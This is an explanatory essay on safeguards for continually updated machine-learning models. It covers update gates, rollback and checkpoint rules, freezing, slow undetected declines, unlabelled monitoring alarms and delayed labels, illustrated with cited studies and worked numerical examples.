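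Suppose one update in 1,000 is bad and loses 500 times as much as a good update gains. If gains and losses simply add up, accepting every update yields an average net gain of 0.50 per proposed update, where 1 is the gain from a good update. A gate that accepts 90% of good updates and 10% of bad ones yields 0.85. A stricter gate that accepts 40% of good updates and 1% of bad ones yields 0.39, which is worse than no gate.

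A second test helps only if it catches bad updates that the first one misses. If two tests each pass 10% of bad updates, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Two probe sets drawn from the same old data probably miss many of the same bad updates.

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, simulated a robot that learns pushing tasks one after another, with 256 updates across 32 runs. Their gates compared the old and new versions in paired trials and accepted an update only if the trials showed that it was good enough. With 2,000 trials per update, a gate using a standard but cautious statistical bound accepted none of the 256. To show that an old skill had lost no more than five percentage points, it needed 4,229 pairs per comparison even if the two versions always did equally well. A second gate, which counted only the trials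 in which the versions' results differed, needed 117 pairs in the same case and accepted 81 of the updates.

When the gates' decisions also shaped later learning, the robot's final success rate was 31.4% with the cautious gate, the same as with freezing, and 59.6% with the second gate. When every update was accepted, the robot reached 100% if it also practised on stored examples of earlier tasks, and 28.1% if it didn't. At least in this very simple simulator, a better learning method raised the success rate more than a gate did.

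### Going back and starting again

The IntFold Team (2025), in *IntFold*, describe a rollback rule for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. It comes from training before release. The loss kept spiking, and an exploding gradient norm preceded the spikes. The team traced the large gradients to one of the model's internal representations, whose values had become abnormally large. They then added two rules, which they call "skip-and-recover":

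- If a value in that representation exceeds 40,000 for some training example, skip the example.
- If the gradient norm of a step passes a set threshold, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with newly sampled batches.

The first rule loses one example, while the second loses all the learning since the checkpoint. The team doesn't report how often either rule was triggered. They suspect that the network's design caused the growth, and additional normalisation layers made the spikes much rarer.

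A deployed system could use everything here except the newly sampled batches, because only training before release has a whole dataset to draw from. A system learning from a stream has to replay the data that came before the failure, skip them, or mix them with stored older examples.

Training on the same data again is sometimes harmless, as it was for Google's language model. But in *ContinualDrive* (2026), which updates driving planners on one group of recorded data after another, one planner collapsed whenever it trained on a particular group, regardless of the order. When that group came last, the driving score fell from 0.823 at the start to 0.318 at the end. Restoring this planner's earlier weights and training it on the same group would probably make it collapse again. Mixing in older examples removed 98.8% of the damage when the group came last, but couldn't help when it came first.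 Averaging the weights over time might also have prevented the collapse, but these runs didn't use it.

The YouTube model went from healthy to useless within 200 updates, so a serving copy that always ran 200 updates behind could have kept the worst weights from users if an alarm had stopped the transfer in time. That delay would be too long for a robot that must react to a failed leg.

Freezing the model is the simplest response, but it hurts performance more when the world changes faster. In ByteDance's simulated week of advertising data, freezing lowered AUC by about 0.4 points, while the simulated robot with the broken leg almost always failed without further learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives another reason why operators freeze models: the tests, security reviews and sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights.

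A frozen model sometimes predicts better than one that keeps updating. In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model and replayed records of automated software builds in order. The loss was 0.1808 when they kept the updates learned during the replay and 0.1274 when they reset to the trained starting point. Some updates failed to lower the loss even on the batch that produced them, and smaller steps didn't reliably improve later predictions.

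### A decline that never trips an alarm

Small declines in performance can add up under Or's probe rule, as they can across Cursor's frequent releases. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the newest probe loss counts for 10% of the moving average, the probe loss can rise by 0.01 with every update without the rule rejecting any of them. At that rate, a ten-class image classifier could go from near-perfect to no better than guessing (a loss of about 2.3) in a little over 200 updates.

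A fixed reference avoids this but can hide a different loss. Ma and Wu give the example of a robot whose success rate on a task rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. A test against the original 0.30 with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept the last version, although the robot has lost the improvement it had made. They propose replacing the reference with a newer version only when trials show that the newer one is at least as good.

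Early measurements can miss slow failures. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) used the first few epochs of ordinary training runs to predict which would fail, and missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of the 19 missed runs had at first looked like normal, moderately successful ones.

Monitoring is harder without labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for classifiers that adapt to unlabelled data. The alarm estimates the error from the model's own uncertainty and recalibrates the estimate as the model changes, using 1,000 labelled examples from before the data shifted. It goes off when a cautious estimate of the average error exceeds the original error by more than a set margin, usually five points. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm over the whole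 run is at most 20%.

On severely noisy images, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It did not go off on satellite images from later years, where the error rose but remained acceptable. It also went off when a model was deliberately made to collapse with an excessive step size. All of these data streams came from stored datasets.

The alarm averages the error since the start, so it reacts more slowly the longer a model has run well. If a model has an error of 20% for 10,000 batches and then gets everything wrong, the average takes another 667 batches to pass 25%. After 100,000 batches at 20%, it takes about 6,700. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

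### A real change that looks like a fault

When the true relation for the linear unit changes from y = 2x to y = 5x, a single update on an input of 3 takes the weight to 4.7. But the probe examples still have the old labels, so the probe loss jumps from 0 to about 33. Or's controller would reject this update and every later one like it, which would prevent the model from learning the new relation.

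Refreshing the probe set with recent labelled examples helps, though a fault in the data feed would then enter the probe set as well. Running the last saved copy on the same recent data as the live model is more informative. If the saved copy does well and the live model does badly, the updates have broken the model and a rollback makes sense. If both do badly, the world has changed or the data are faulty, and a rollback won't help. Distinguishing a real change from faulty data usually takes a person or a separate check on the data, such as a unit check that would catch distances recorded in metres instead of kilometres.

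Even a correct rollback may restore an unsuitable model if the environment has drifted since the checkpoint was saved, as Ma and Wu note.

### Labels that arrive days late

Some outcomes take days to appear. A shop may credit an advertisement with a purchase made up to a week after the click. If its model updates every minute, it makes about 10,000 updates in that week, so an alarm based on the true error could come thousands of updates too late.

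Old labelled probe examples, gradient norms and the spread of the predictions are available immediately. They can reveal a divergence or a collapse to one answer within a few updates, but they are poor indicators of whether users' behaviour has changed. That has to be judged from labels that arrive later, and by then the system may need a copy saved more than a week earlier.

Rollback also has to handle labels that have not yet arrived. A system that restores old weights but loses track of these labels may train on some twice and never on others. Zou and Donz therefore save the list of pending feedback and the position in the stream along with the weights when they pause a session. A recommender also needs to record which version of the model made each suggestion, so that engineers can exclude clicks on suggestions from a broken version.
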